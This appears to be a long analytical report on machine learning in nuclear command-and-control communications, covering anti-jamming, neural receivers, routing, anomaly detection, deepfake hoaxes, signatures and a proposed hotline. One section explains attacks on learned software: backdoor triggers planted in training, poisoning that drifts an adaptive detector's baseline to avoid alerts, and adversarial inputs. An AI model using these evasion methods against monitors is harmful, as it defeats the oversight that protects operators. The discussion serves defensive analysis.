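A jammer drowns out a signal by transmitting noise on the same frequency. The traditional defence is frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver jump between channels in an order they both generate from a secret key. If a jammer can block one of *N* channels at a time and cannot predict the next hop, a fraction 1 − 1/*N* of transmissions gets through, or 93.75% with 16 channels.

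Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward, might do better. In a typical setup from Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, the state is whether the jammer hit the last transmission. The action is a choice of channel, power and signal format, and the reward is the amount of data that gets through. The program keeps a table with a value *Q* for each action in each state, and usually picks the action with the highest value. After each attempt it updates the table:

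new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate α sets how much one result changes a value in the table, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count.

Suppose the jammer has just disrupted a transmission, and the table lists a value of 0.5 for switching channels and 0.4 for staying. The program switches, and the message gets through for a reward of 1. The best action in the new state has a value of 0.8. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, as in the paper, the value of switching rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.76 − 0.5) = 0.626. If the jammer had followed the transmitter to the new channel, the value would have fallen to about 0.498. Over many attempts, the program increasingly chooses whatever works against this particular jammer.

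In a simulation with two channels, the program received about twice the reward of a transmitter that changed channels periodically at fixed power. On a single channel, it learned to lower its power until the jammer's detector missed the signal, which no hopping schedule would do. The comparison is weak, however, because neither transmitter hopped according to a secret key. Training took 4 million time slots, and each time the simulated jammer moved closer to the transmitter, jamming rose sharply before the program adapted.

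Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025), in *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, simulated a fairer contest, with ten channels and a conventional hopping radio for comparison. Against jammers that followed a fixed pattern, conventional hopping achieved about 65% of the maximum throughput, and a standard deep reinforcement learning program achieved 97%. They then tested their own improved program against a jammer that was also learning. The program achieved about 95% when the jammer's strategy stayed fixed, but only 70% when the jammer updated its strategy as often as the program did. In their main tests the jammer updated a tenth as often, although a real opponent would have no reason to update so slowly.

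Learning therefore helps mainly against an opponent with predictable habits. *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk, 2026) describes a third simulation, in which the jammer recorded a drone's hops between channels and tried to predict the next one. The drone's program ended up using all 16 channels almost equally, and 96–97% of its transmissions avoided the jammer. Grekhov and colleagues present this as the discovery of random hopping, but a radio hopping according to a good secret key would avoid the jammer nearly 94% of the time in the same conditions, without training. Using every channel equally also doesn't prove that the hops are unpredictable, because a radio that steps through channels 1 to 16 in order does the same, and any jammer could follow it.

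The need for feedback is a further obstacle to using this method in nuclear command. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the receiver chooses the channel and tells the transmitter over a separate control link that always works. A submarine listening for a VLF broadcast cannot safely send such messages. The method is better suited to satellite and aircraft links with steady two-way traffic. Even there, it seems wiser to keep secret-key frequency hopping as the default and use the program only to rule out channels that are plainly unusable.

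### Recovering a weak signal

A signal reaches the receiver weakened, delayed and mixed with its own reflections. The transmitter inserts known symbols, called pilots, among the data so that the receiver can correct for this. The receiver measures *y* = *hx* + noise, where *x* is the transmitted symbol and *h* is the effect of the path. At a pilot, the receiver knows *x*, so it can estimate *h* as *y*/*x*. It then fills in *h* between the pilots, divides the received data by *h*, and passes the result to an error-correcting decoder.

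In a neural receiver, a network trained on many pairs of sent and received signals takes over some or all of these steps. *Has The Physical Layer Matured?* (2026) distinguishes four levels, from replacing one processing step to replacing the whole chain. The easiest level to adopt is replacing a single step while keeping its inputs and outputs unchanged. It should also suit nuclear links best, because engineers can test the new step separately and put the old one back.

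*Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a … Neural Receiver* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports over-the-air tests of neural receivers in an indoor corridor, using 5G mobile-phone signals. The researchers built a computer model of the corridor from a radar scan, calculated how radio waves would travel through it, and trained a neural receiver on about 28,700 of the resulting examples. They compared this receiver with a conventional one and with a neural receiver trained on the phone industry's standard channel models. The table gives the average data rates at three of the five test positions.

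| Position | Conventional | Neural, standard training | Neural, trained on the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line of sight | 15.5 Mb/s | 9.5 Mb/s | 23.9 Mb/s |
| Around a corner | 4.1 Mb/s | 2.4 Mb/s | 16.2 Mb/s |
| Hardest position | 3.4 Mb/s | 0 Mb/s | 3.7 Mb/s |

The network trained on the corridor outperformed the other two receivers at every position, and its rate around the corner was almost four times that of the conventional receiver. But the network with standard training did worse than the conventional receiver at all three positions in the table and delivered nothing at the hardest one. Whether the neural receiver was an improvement therefore depended on its training data. At the hardest position, which most resembles a degraded link, even the best network gained only 9%.

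Some of the advantage may come from knowing the site rather than from using a neural network. *On the Impact of Site-Specific Training for a Real-World 5G NR System* (2026) reports that a conventional receiver also made fewer errors when its built-in assumptions about the channel came from measurements at the site. A military could collect such measurements for a fixed ground station, but this would be much harder for a bomber that might be anywhere or a link whose surroundings a war has changed.

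A larger field study gives more reason to think that neural receivers can work in unfamiliar places. Luostari, Korpi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Site Transfer and Spatial Forgetting in OTA-Trained Neural Receivers*, used real signals recorded at eight sites. They set aside the site least like the others, an industrial area of steel halls where the transmitter was in a moving vehicle, and varied the network's exposure to signals from it.

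Even a network trained only on simulated signals needed 1.6 to 2.3 decibels less signal than a simple conventional receiver to reach the same error rate, with the gain depending on that rate. Training on real signals from the other seven sites raised the gain to 1.9 to 2.4 decibels. Adjusting that network with 1,000 recordings from the industrial site raised it to 2.0 to 2.9 decibels, but reduced the gain at the other sites by up to 0.1 decibels. Luostari and colleagues chose the conventional receiver for its simplicity and note that a stronger one exists, so the gain over good existing equipment would be smaller.

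A gain of 2.9 decibels means that a receiver needs only about half the signal power. On a VLF broadcast, operators can already gain 3 decibels by halving the transmission speed. If a neural receiver achieved the 2.9-decibel gain on VLF, which nobody has shown publicly, operators could send an order in about half the time with the same reliability. It would not get an order through if the transmitters were gone.

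The field study also shows how hard it is to collect training data for the worst conditions. To train the network, the researchers had to know what each transmission contained, so they decoded the transmissions with a strong error-correcting code and discarded the fewer than 1% that failed to decode. On a nuclear link, the discarded signals would be the ones most worth learning to recover. Engineers could avoid this problem by transmitting test messages whose contents they know, but they could not reproduce every kind of jamming or damage that a war might bring.

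### Failures that give no warning

Elnashar (2026), in *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?*, simulated a publicly available neural receiver in 16 settings, some outside its training. It matched a conventional receiver in ten, beat it by 1 to 2 decibels in three, and was worse by about 2 decibels in one. In another setting, which imitated a very fast-moving transmitter, the neural receiver worked and the conventional one failed.

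The remaining setting is the most worrying for nuclear use. The neural receiver had trained on signals with one or two pilot symbols per block, and Elnashar tested it on signals with three. More pilots should make reception easier, and the conventional receiver made no block errors once the signal was reasonably strong. The neural receiver got every block wrong, however strong the signal. Its output had the usual format and level of confidence, so ordinary monitoring would not have raised an alarm. The 5G standard allows three pilots per block, so a routine change of settings at the other end of a link could cause this failure.

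Elnashar proposes running both receivers at once and using the conventional output whenever they disagree on more than 5% of bits. This almost completely fixed the three-pilot case. But in the fast-moving case, where the conventional receiver was failing, the rule often chose the wrong output and the link failed. A second rule, which favoured the more confident receiver, worked in the fast-moving case but only partly in the three-pilot case. The first rule can fail because disagreement shows that at least one receiver is wrong but not which one, and the second because a neural network can be confident and wrong.

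A nuclear link has a better option, because its messages are short and sent slowly. Both receivers could decode the whole message, and the equipment could then accept whichever version passed an error-detecting check. Elnashar considered a similar design but set it aside because it needed too much computation for a phone network, which has about a millisecond for each block, and decoding alone took about 9 milliseconds on the test computers. At 50 bits a second, a single bit takes 20 milliseconds to arrive, so decoding twice would cause no noticeable delay. With a 32-bit check, random errors would pass about once in 4 billion tries, and a second receiver would only double that risk. The crew would still compare the order with their sealed authenticators.

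With this design, if a neural receiver failed, the crew would be no worse off than with the old equipment. Missile warning lacks this safeguard because a radar echo carries no code.

Testing for rare failures also takes far more trials than most radio experiments include. Elnashar simulated 200 blocks at each signal strength. If a receiver makes no errors in 200 trials, engineers can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 1.5%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Although a military could easily run that many on a quiet day, the result would apply only to similar conditions, and it could not run any trials in the aftermath of a nuclear attack.

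### Forecasting high-frequency radio

High-frequency (HF) radio, at 3 to 30 megahertz, can cross oceans without a satellite because the ionosphere, an electrically charged region of the upper atmosphere, bends the signal back to earth. This makes HF a natural backup if satellites fail, but operators have to choose a frequency that works at the time they transmit. As *Wideband HF Skywave Propagation* (2026) explains, signals above a maximum usable frequency pass through the ionosphere into space. Absorption and noise overwhelm signals below a minimum frequency. Doubling the frequency cuts absorption to a quarter.

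Both limits shift with the time of day and the activity of the sun. *Forecasting Local Ionospheric Parameters Using Transformers* (Alford-Lago, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network trained to forecast the ionosphere 24 hours ahead from the previous three days of measurements. Some of the researchers were at US Navy laboratories. Their data cover 2000 to 2023, and they tested the network only at measuring stations it had not trained on. The network's forecasts include the critical frequency, the highest at which the ionosphere reflects a signal sent straight up.

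The new forecast of the critical frequency had a typical error of 0.60 megahertz, compared with 1.34 for the standard model, which gives monthly averages. For a signal striking the ionosphere at a slant, the maximum usable frequency is roughly the critical frequency divided by the cosine of the angle from vertical. At 60 degrees, this is twice the critical frequency, so the error also doubles, to about 1.2 megahertz with the new forecast and 2.7 with the standard model. An operator with the better forecast could work closer to the maximum, where absorption is lowest.

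Without deep learning, a simple linear formula based on the same recent measurements had an error of 0.64 megahertz, achieving about 95% of the improvement over the monthly averages. A linear formula is easy to inspect, which would matter more in a nuclear system than reducing the error by another 0.04 megahertz.

The network also gives a range for each forecast, which helps an operator decide how much margin to leave. Its 90% ranges contained the true value about 89% of the time on average, but Alford-Lago and colleagues found that many individual ranges were too wide or too narrow. Only 144 of the roughly 77,000 test periods came from high latitudes, a serious gap for nuclear forces because the shortest routes between the United States and Russia cross the Arctic.

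A high-altitude nuclear explosion would be a much bigger problem because it adds to the charged particles in the lower ionosphere, which absorb HF signals. Nobody has set off a nuclear weapon at high altitude since 1962, so the training data contain nothing like it. Suppose the usable range is 4 to 10 megahertz and an explosion makes absorption nine times as strong at every frequency. Because absorption falls with the square of the frequency, the minimum usable frequency would triple to 12 megahertz, above the 10 megahertz maximum, and no frequency would work. A model trained on ordinary days might still recommend 8 megahertz.

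In such conditions, operators would do better to measure the ionosphere directly, with an instrument that sends pulses upwards and times the echoes. A physics-based model of the explosion might also help. Machine learning seems most useful here before the first explosion, in a crisis or a conventional war in which an opponent has disabled satellites.

### Finding a way through a damaged network

A mesh network has many relay points, or nodes, with several routes between them, so that messages can get around a broken link. CATALINK, the proposed global crisis link, would use one. In conventional routing, each node signals the others when one of its links fails, and every node recalculates the shortest path. This works well when links are either up or down, but less well when a link is slow, or jammed every few seconds, and still counts as open.

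Reinforcement learning can help with these half-working links. Each node estimates how long a message will take to reach its destination through each neighbour, and corrects the estimate after every message. The rule is the same as the one used against jammers, except that delivery time replaces reward and the shortest time replaces the highest value.

For example, a node estimates that delivery will take 4 seconds through neighbour B and 6 seconds through neighbour C. Then damage further along B's route raises the true time through B to 13 seconds. With a learning rate of 0.5, one message raises the estimate for B to 8.5 seconds, and the node switches to C. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises to 4.9, then 5.7, then 6.4, so the node sends three messages through B before it switches. With a high learning rate, the node responds faster to damage but also abandons a good route after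 a single unlucky delay.

Three slow messages would hardly matter on a busy network, but a nuclear network might carry only one important message. Engineers could keep the estimates current by constantly sending test messages, although these create their own risk, as the false alarms of June 1980 showed.

Learned routing would also have to beat the existing practice of sending a launch order by several routes at once. If each of five routes independently has a 60% chance of surviving, at least one copy gets through about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). To match that with a single route, a learned program would have to find one that was 99% reliable, and a badly damaged network may not have one. The calculation assumes that the routes fail independently, but the supposedly separate lines of 1961 failed together.

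### Spotting intruders and failing equipment

Anomaly detection is the most familiar way to protect a network with machine learning. A program learns what normal traffic or equipment readings look like and alerts an operator to departures from them. It needs no examples of attacks, which is an advantage in nuclear systems, where such examples are scarce.

A good reason for monitoring of this kind is that engineers cannot find every flaw in advance. In a chapter of *Project on Nuclear Issues* (Conant, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2017), Dunnmon cites a rule of thumb of one error per thousand lines of code. By that rule, a 2011 version of the Linux operating system, with about 15 million lines, would contain about 15,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but a single harmful error can be enough to let an intruder in.

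Simple checks can detect many failures without machine learning. A temperature alarm could have caught the motor that overheated in 1961, and a rule that test messages must report zero missiles could have caught the chip that failed in 1980. Machine learning is more useful when each reading is within its normal range but the combination is unusual, such as when a radio draws slightly more power than usual while making slightly more errors.

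The fallback rule for neural receivers is a small anomaly detector. With three pilots, it correctly rejected the neural output in about 95% of blocks. It also rejected the neural output in 6% to 24% of blocks in the ten settings where the neural and conventional receivers performed equally well, so those rejections did no harm.

A false alarm does much more harm if the response is to shut down a link. Operators should shut a link only if the chance that it is compromised, times the harm of leaving it open, exceeds the chance that it is healthy, times the harm of losing it. If losing a healthy link is half as bad as leaving a compromised one open, they should act when they think the chance of compromise is above one in three. If the link is the last one to a bomber base, losing it might be three times as bad as leaving it open while compromised, and they should wait until the chance is above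 three in four. A detector whose threshold suits peacetime would cut links too readily in a war.

An alert also gives little evidence of who is responsible. Conant and colleagues note that tracing a cyberattack to its source usually takes weeks. In a crisis, leaders might conclude from an alert that someone was inside their command network but have to guess who. If they blamed their rival for the work of a criminal or a third state, the alert would have contributed to a misperception even though it was accurate. Operators should therefore report an anomaly only as an anomaly, and say separately whether anyone knows its cause.

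### Attacks on the learned software

*Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (Falcone, 2019), a master's thesis by a US Navy officer, groups the weak points of these systems under data, algorithms and the individual user. An opponent can exploit the first two without breaking any code in the usual sense, because a learned program's behaviour depends on the examples it trained on and the signals it receives.

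One method is to change the input slightly in a way that makes the program err. A simplified example shows why a small change can be enough. Suppose a program adds up 8,568 measurements, the number of cells in each block of signal that Chen and colleagues' receiver processed, and decides by whether the total is positive. Random noise pushes some measurements up and others down, so most of it cancels, and the total shifts by only about 93 times the change in each measurement (93 is roughly the square root of 8,568). An attacker who could push every measurement in the same direction would shift the total by 8,568 times the change, about 93 times as much as noise of the same size. A conventional receiver uses the same effect to pick a faint signal out of noise.

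Real neural networks are more complicated, but researchers have used this method to fool ones that identify types of radio signal, with much weaker interference than ordinary jamming requires. The attack is harder over the air than in a computer, because the attacker has to know a good deal about the network and the interference changes on its way to the receiver. Training the network on altered examples usually restores some of the lost accuracy, but often makes the network slightly less accurate on clean signals. Military links have a further defence if the equipment removes a secret spreading code from the signal before passing it to the network. An attacker without the code should then find it very hard to do more than add random noise.

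Poisoning, or corrupting the training data, is a greater danger for programs that keep learning while in use. Suppose an anomaly detector raises an alert when a reading is more than three standard deviations from normal, and recalculates "normal" every week from recent readings. An intruder could shift the reading by two standard deviations a week and, after ten weeks, have moved it by 20 without triggering an alert. Engineers can prevent this by also comparing readings with a fixed record from a period they trust. Anti-jamming programs are similarly vulnerable because much of their training data comes from the jammer's own behaviour. An opponent could jam predictably during exercises and then differently in a war.

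Wehsener and colleagues add that data poisoning can do harm even when leaders know about it. Leaders who suspect tampering may also doubt sound data, which could lead to paralysis or unintended escalation. A rumour of poisoning might therefore be enough to benefit an opponent.

Backdoors are harder to find because a program with one behaves normally until it receives a particular trigger planted during training. If the trigger were one specific 64-bit pattern, a tester trying a million patterns a second would need more than 580,000 years to try them all. Prevention has to come earlier, through control over who supplies the data and trains the model. Wehsener and colleagues describe defence contractors as an easy target. They also cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges even though the plant's computers had no connection to the internet.

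An opponent may also try to learn how a model behaves, for example by sending it many inputs and recording its answers, and then practice attacks on a copy. A receiver that never transmits reveals very little, but anyone in range of an anti-jamming transmitter can observe which channels it chooses. If a military adapted a public model, like the one Elnashar tested, its opponents could start from that same model.

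These attacks require skill and preparation, and ordinary jamming or a missile aimed at the transmitter might achieve the same result more reliably. An attack on the software is most attractive when the attacker wants it to go unnoticed.

### Reliability in long chains

Even if each learned component works 99.9% of the time and faults are independent, a chain of 39 components works only about 96% of the time (0.999³⁹), and a chain of 93 about 91%. The low and high counts of American candidate systems are 39 and 93, though nobody would connect them all in a single chain.

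Backups greatly improve the result, provided they don't fail for the same reasons as the originals. In the table, a link or component with a backup fails only if both copies fail.

| Arrangement | 39 components | 93 components |
|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 96.2% | 91.1% |
| Two complete chains, independent faults | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Every component has a backup, independent faults | 99.996% | 99.991% |
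| Every component has a backup, one fault in ten shared | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Every component has a backup, all faults shared | 96.2% | 91.1% |

Backing up each component is better than building a second chain because it lets a message get past a fault in one place and a different fault further on. But if even one fault in ten affects both copies, the chance of failure is about a hundred times as high as with independent faults, and if both copies share every fault, the backup gives no protection.

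Learned components share faults easily. Two copies of the same neural network will make the same mistake on the same signal, and different networks trained on the same data may do so too. A software update can give every copy a new flaw on the same day. Ordinary hardware is different, since identical motors seldom wear out in the same hour.

A backup also has to fail visibly. The system can use the other copy if a component produces nothing, but if the component produces a wrong answer that looks right, the system needs a code, a third answer or a person to choose between the two. A system that accepts a message from either copy also has about twice as many chances to accept a false one, which makes it harder to meet the requirement never to launch without an order.

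The best backup for a neural receiver is probably the conventional receiver it was meant to replace. In Elnashar's 16 settings, the neural receiver failed completely only with three pilots, and the conventional one only with the very fast-moving transmitter. Equipment that decoded both outputs and kept whichever passed the check should have worked in all 16.

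## Impersonation, authentication and the design of a trusted hotline

An error-detecting check can show whether noise has damaged a message, but it does not protect against impersonation, because an impostor can calculate a valid check as easily as the real sender can. Launch crews have sealed codes to confirm that an order is authentic. Leaders who simply telephone each other often have no comparable safeguard, and hoaxers have been getting past their staff for more than 20 years, mostly without AI.

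### Hoaxes with and without AI

Walker (2022), in *Playing Telephone*, lists 20 successful hoaxes on leaders and other senior politicians between 2003 and 2022. The Russian comedy duo Vovan and Lexus probably made 14 of them. They deny working for Russian intelligence, but the British government blamed the Russian state after they reached two British ministers in March 2022. To reach the defence minister, someone claiming to be an aide at the Ukrainian embassy emailed one government department, which forwarded the request to the Ministry of Defence. Walker describes the security lapses up to then as "broadly procedural".

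The most dangerous known hoax also came before convincing voice cloning. In November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president with war. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that officials had put the call through without the usual checks because of the tension, and that Pakistan then placed its air force on high alert. India said Mukherjee had not made the call. Pakistani officials replied that the call, which did not go through a hotline, had come from a number at India's foreign ministry, but callers can falsify the number a phone displays.

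| Year | Impersonation | Channel | AI? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | India's foreign minister, to Pakistan's president | Telephone | No | India denied making the call |
| 2020 | UN secretary-general, to Poland's president | Telephone | No sign of it | The hoaxers published a recording |
| 2022 | Ukraine's president, announcing a surrender | Hacked news website and social media | Yes | Poor quality and a quick denial |
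| 2022 | Mayor of Kyiv, to other European mayors | Video calls | Probably not | Odd requests |
| 2024 | Ukraine's former foreign minister, to a US senator | Video call | Yes | Odd questions |
| 2025 | US secretary of state, to foreign ministers and others | Voicemails and texts on Signal | Yes | Not publicly explained |

The Polish president, Andrzej Duda, talked to the caller posing as the secretary-general for about ten minutes. He said afterwards that he began to wonder whether the call was real when the caller pronounced the name of a Polish vodka too well.

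The hoax video calls made in the name of Kyiv's mayor, Vitali Klitschko, in 2022 probably used edited footage of a real interview, although they are a popular example of a deepfake. Steins cites them as AI impersonation, as does the OECD's AI-written database entry *Deepfake Klitschko Impersonation Deceives European Mayors* (2022). Meyer (2022) reported in *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe* that the journalist Daniel Laufer had found exact matches between published images of the calls and frames from an interview Klitschko gave that April. Laufer suggested that the hoaxers had cut the interview into clips and played them to fit the conversation. Two Russian comedians claimed responsibility, according to Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022).

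At least two of the invitations came from a false email address. Vienna's mayor noticed nothing and issued a press release about the call. Berlin's mayor, Franziska Giffey, talked for about 15 minutes before the call raised suspicion, according to DW's *Vitali Klitschko fake tricks Berlin mayor* (2022). The caller had asked to speak Russian through an interpreter, although Klitschko speaks fluent German, and wanted help sending Ukrainian men home to fight.

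The other recent cases did involve AI. The surrender video of March 2022 was a poor deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky, who soon posted a genuine video to contradict it. In September 2024, a convincing live imitation of Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister, appeared on a video call with Senator Ben Cardin. Cardin ended the call when the questions became strangely political. The following summer, the State Department warned that someone using AI to imitate Marco Rubio's voice and writing style had contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. Officials described the attempts as unsuccessful.

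Targets who detected an impersonator on a live call usually did so because the caller asked for something strange, and rarely because of a flaw in the voice or picture. Suspicion of strange requests would be a poor safeguard in a nuclear crisis, when the real leader might well say things that no leader has said before.

### Detecting a synthetic voice or face

Deepfake detectors are usually neural networks trained on genuine and synthetic recordings. They do much worse on fakes found online than in laboratory tests. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a 2025 paper that tested detectors on recordings that had circulated online the year before, reported that the best commercial detectors classified about 78% of videos and 89% of audio clips correctly. Both detectors and fakes have presumably improved since then.

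Even a fairly accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms, because fake calls are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 calls to a leader's office is fake, and a detector correctly classifies 89% of both genuine and fake calls. Out of 1,000 calls, it would flag about 110 genuine ones and probably the fake one.

Rejecting a genuine call could be very dangerous. In the earlier example of a leader waiting for a denial, silence on an ordinary hotline raised the estimated probability of an attack from 9% to 33%. If software wrongly labelled a genuine denial as a forgery, the leader might become even more suspicious than after silence, because an attacker has a motive to forge a denial.

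A detector of synthetic media estimates whether a machine produced the sound or picture, but the leader needs to know who is calling. Even a perfect detector could have passed a human mimic, who uses a real voice, or the clips of Klitschko, which were real footage. If a hotline used AI to translate speech aloud, the detector might correctly classify the real leader's translated words as synthetic.

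The easiest response to a doubtful call is to hang up and ring back through a channel the two governments have already agreed on. This would have exposed most of the live hoaxes in the table within minutes, without anyone having to judge whether the voice was real. It works only if a trusted second channel exists and still functions, and an attacker could try to block it. A detector could help by prompting staff to call back, provided they treat its alert as a reason to check and don't cut off the caller automatically.

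The link between Washington and Moscow carries only text, so it can't be used to imitate a leader's voice or face. But a language model can imitate a leader's writing style, so a text link needs some other proof of the sender's identity.

### Biometric checks

Steins recommends that a hotline device check the sender's voice, fingerprint, eye or face before it transmits. These biometric checks work in roughly the same way. For a voice check, a neural network converts recordings of the leader into a list of numbers, which the system stores. When someone later uses the device, the system converts their voice in the same way and accepts them if the two lists are similar enough to pass a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but is also more likely to reject the real leader when they are ill, exhausted or speaking over a bad line.

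Voice cloning is a direct threat to this method, because cloning software is trained to produce speech that resembles the target's recordings. Meyer reports that in 2022 Amazon demonstrated a system that could imitate a voice from less than a minute of audio. Most leaders have hours of speeches online. Walker still suggested voice recognition as one way to identify callers that year. By 2025 Steins rated voiceprints the easiest biometric to misuse and eye scans the hardest. These ratings are judgements, not based on measured error rates. Their order seems right, though a stolen eye scan would be a lasting problem because a leader can't change their eyes.

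Where a leader's biometric scan is compared with the stored record matters more than which part of the body is scanned. If the receiving government makes the comparison, the sending government must first give its rival a detailed biometric record of its leader, which the rival could use to make forgeries. If the sender's own device makes it, the receiver learns only that a machine in the other capital reported a match, and must trust that machine and have some way to confirm that the report came from it. Biometrics can therefore help a state stop its own staff or an intruder from misusing its hotline, but they give a rival little independent assurance.

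Fingerprint checks could also lock out a legitimate sender. If an attack killed the president, the successor's fingerprints might not be on file. A workable device would need to recognise several possible successors, or accept a code in place of a fingerprint.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature lets the receiver check a message without trusting the channel that carried it. The sender signs the message with a private key, which it keeps secret, and the receiver checks the signature with a mathematically related public key, which the sender can give to anyone. RSA, one of the oldest methods, is easy to follow with small numbers.

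To make the keys, a government picks two secret prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. It then picks two exponents whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, such as 3 and 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. The public key consists of 33 and the exponent 3, and officials give it to the rival government in peacetime. The private key is the exponent 7.

To sign a message, the sender's equipment first reduces it to a short number called a hash, which would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one letter. Suppose the hash is 4. The equipment raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. It sends this number with the message as the signature.

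The receiver raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. It also calculates the hash of the message that arrived. If this hash is also 4, the message is intact and whoever signed it had the private key. If someone has changed the message in transit and its hash is now 5, the two numbers differ and the receiver rejects the message. Real signatures add random padding and use hashes of at least 256 bits, so that a forger cannot realistically find a second message with the same hash.

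Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and then work out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and the method is secure only while nobody can factor such numbers. Messages also need a serial number and a time. Otherwise an opponent could record a genuine "we are standing down" in one crisis and replay it in the next.

A signature check virtually never rejects a genuine sender if the message is undamaged and the keys are right, so it avoids the main drawback of deepfake detection. Noise can make the check fail, because a single wrong bit changes the hash, but ordinary error correction or a request to resend would usually fix that. Signatures are clearly the best of the three defences for keeping out impostors. Biometric checks are useful mainly for controlling access to the signing device, and deepfake detectors are useful mainly for screening calls that arrive on ordinary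 telephones.

A valid signature does not prove that a message is true, that it was sent freely or that the leader approved its wording. An attacking state can sign a false denial with its own genuine key, so a signature would not change the likelihood ratio of 0.96 for a denial in the earlier example. The signer may also be acting under duress. Governments could agree on a harmless-looking phrase that means "I am being forced to send this", but they would have to trust a rival to keep it secret. Finally, an intruder who controls the device might show the leader one message and sign another. The receiver would then see a valid signature on words the leader had never approved, so the hardware and software at each end matter as much as the mathematics.

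### AI and the mathematics behind the codes

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so operators will have to replace the affected methods rather than correct a programming mistake. The companies did not name the methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings.

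They support a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The new standards replace public-key methods, so the weaknesses are probably in those methods, perhaps including some commonly used for digital signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

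On 2 December, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA had already referred to the discoveries in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged industry to upgrade quickly. Geller (2026) reported the next day in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts knew of no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, which does not rule out a weakness in some widely used methods.

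The NSA aimed its advice on quantum-resistant encryption mainly at the government's most sensitive classified and military networks (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). These presumably include nuclear communications. Operators are supposed to list the public-key methods they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, and the federal deadline for completing the switch has moved from 2035 to 2030.

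The hardest part for nuclear forces is equipment that operators cannot update, because radios and computers stay in service for decades. In a 2019 remark quoted by the Nautilus Institute, General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, asked how anyone could certify a system "30, 40, 50 years in the future". AI has made that question harder to answer, because a signature method that withstood 40 years of attacks by people may not last much longer against attacks that use AI to do the mathematics.

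The security of the replacements is also uncertain. In separate research, Anthropic found a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack does not break either standard. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions. But the reviewers expect the attack to improve, and they recommend using the highest security level each application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that operators can replace a method quickly.

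A hotline's encryption needs to stay secure for longer than its authentication. An opponent can record encrypted messages today and read them in 20 years if the encryption fails by then. A forged signature is useful only while the receiver still accepts the old key, so replacing the key promptly solves that problem. But equipment that accepts new methods needs a way to receive them, and an intruder could use the same route to install a weak one. It seems safer for officials to deliver replacements by hand than for the hotline to download them.

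Post-quantum signatures are also long. The table compares them with an older signature and with a shared-key tag, a short code that the sender calculates from the message and a key that only the two sides hold. The receiver repeats the calculation to check the tag. The times assume 50 bits a second, the speed of the American very low frequency broadcast to submarines.

| Proof of origin | Size in bits | Transmission time |
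|---|---|---|
| Shared-key tag | 128 | 3 seconds |
| Common elliptic-curve signature | 512 | 10 seconds |
| ML-DSA, lowest security level | 19,360 | 6.5 minutes |
| ML-DSA, highest security level | 37,016 | 12 minutes |
| Hash-based standard, shortest version | 62,848 | 21 minutes |

These differences hardly matter on an internet or satellite link, but on the slow radio links that might survive a nuclear attack, sending a new signature could take longer than the president has to decide. Shared keys suit such links much better, but they must be exchanged in advance.

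### CATALINK

CATALINK, the best-developed plan for a new hotline, uses shared keys. It grew out of a suggestion by Eric Grosse, a former vice president for security engineering at Google, at a Stanford workshop in January 2019. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, now runs the project. CATALINK would supplement existing hotlines and each state's own NC3 rather than replace them.

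The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* describes a hotline in which a message would pass through three parts. An official types the message into the Puck, a small single-purpose computer that encrypts it and passes it to the Broker. The Broker then chooses a network, which might be the internet, a satellite or ROCCS, a permanently active mesh network that uses many radio frequencies and is meant to keep working when everything else has failed. The recipient's Puck sends a receipt only after decrypting the message.

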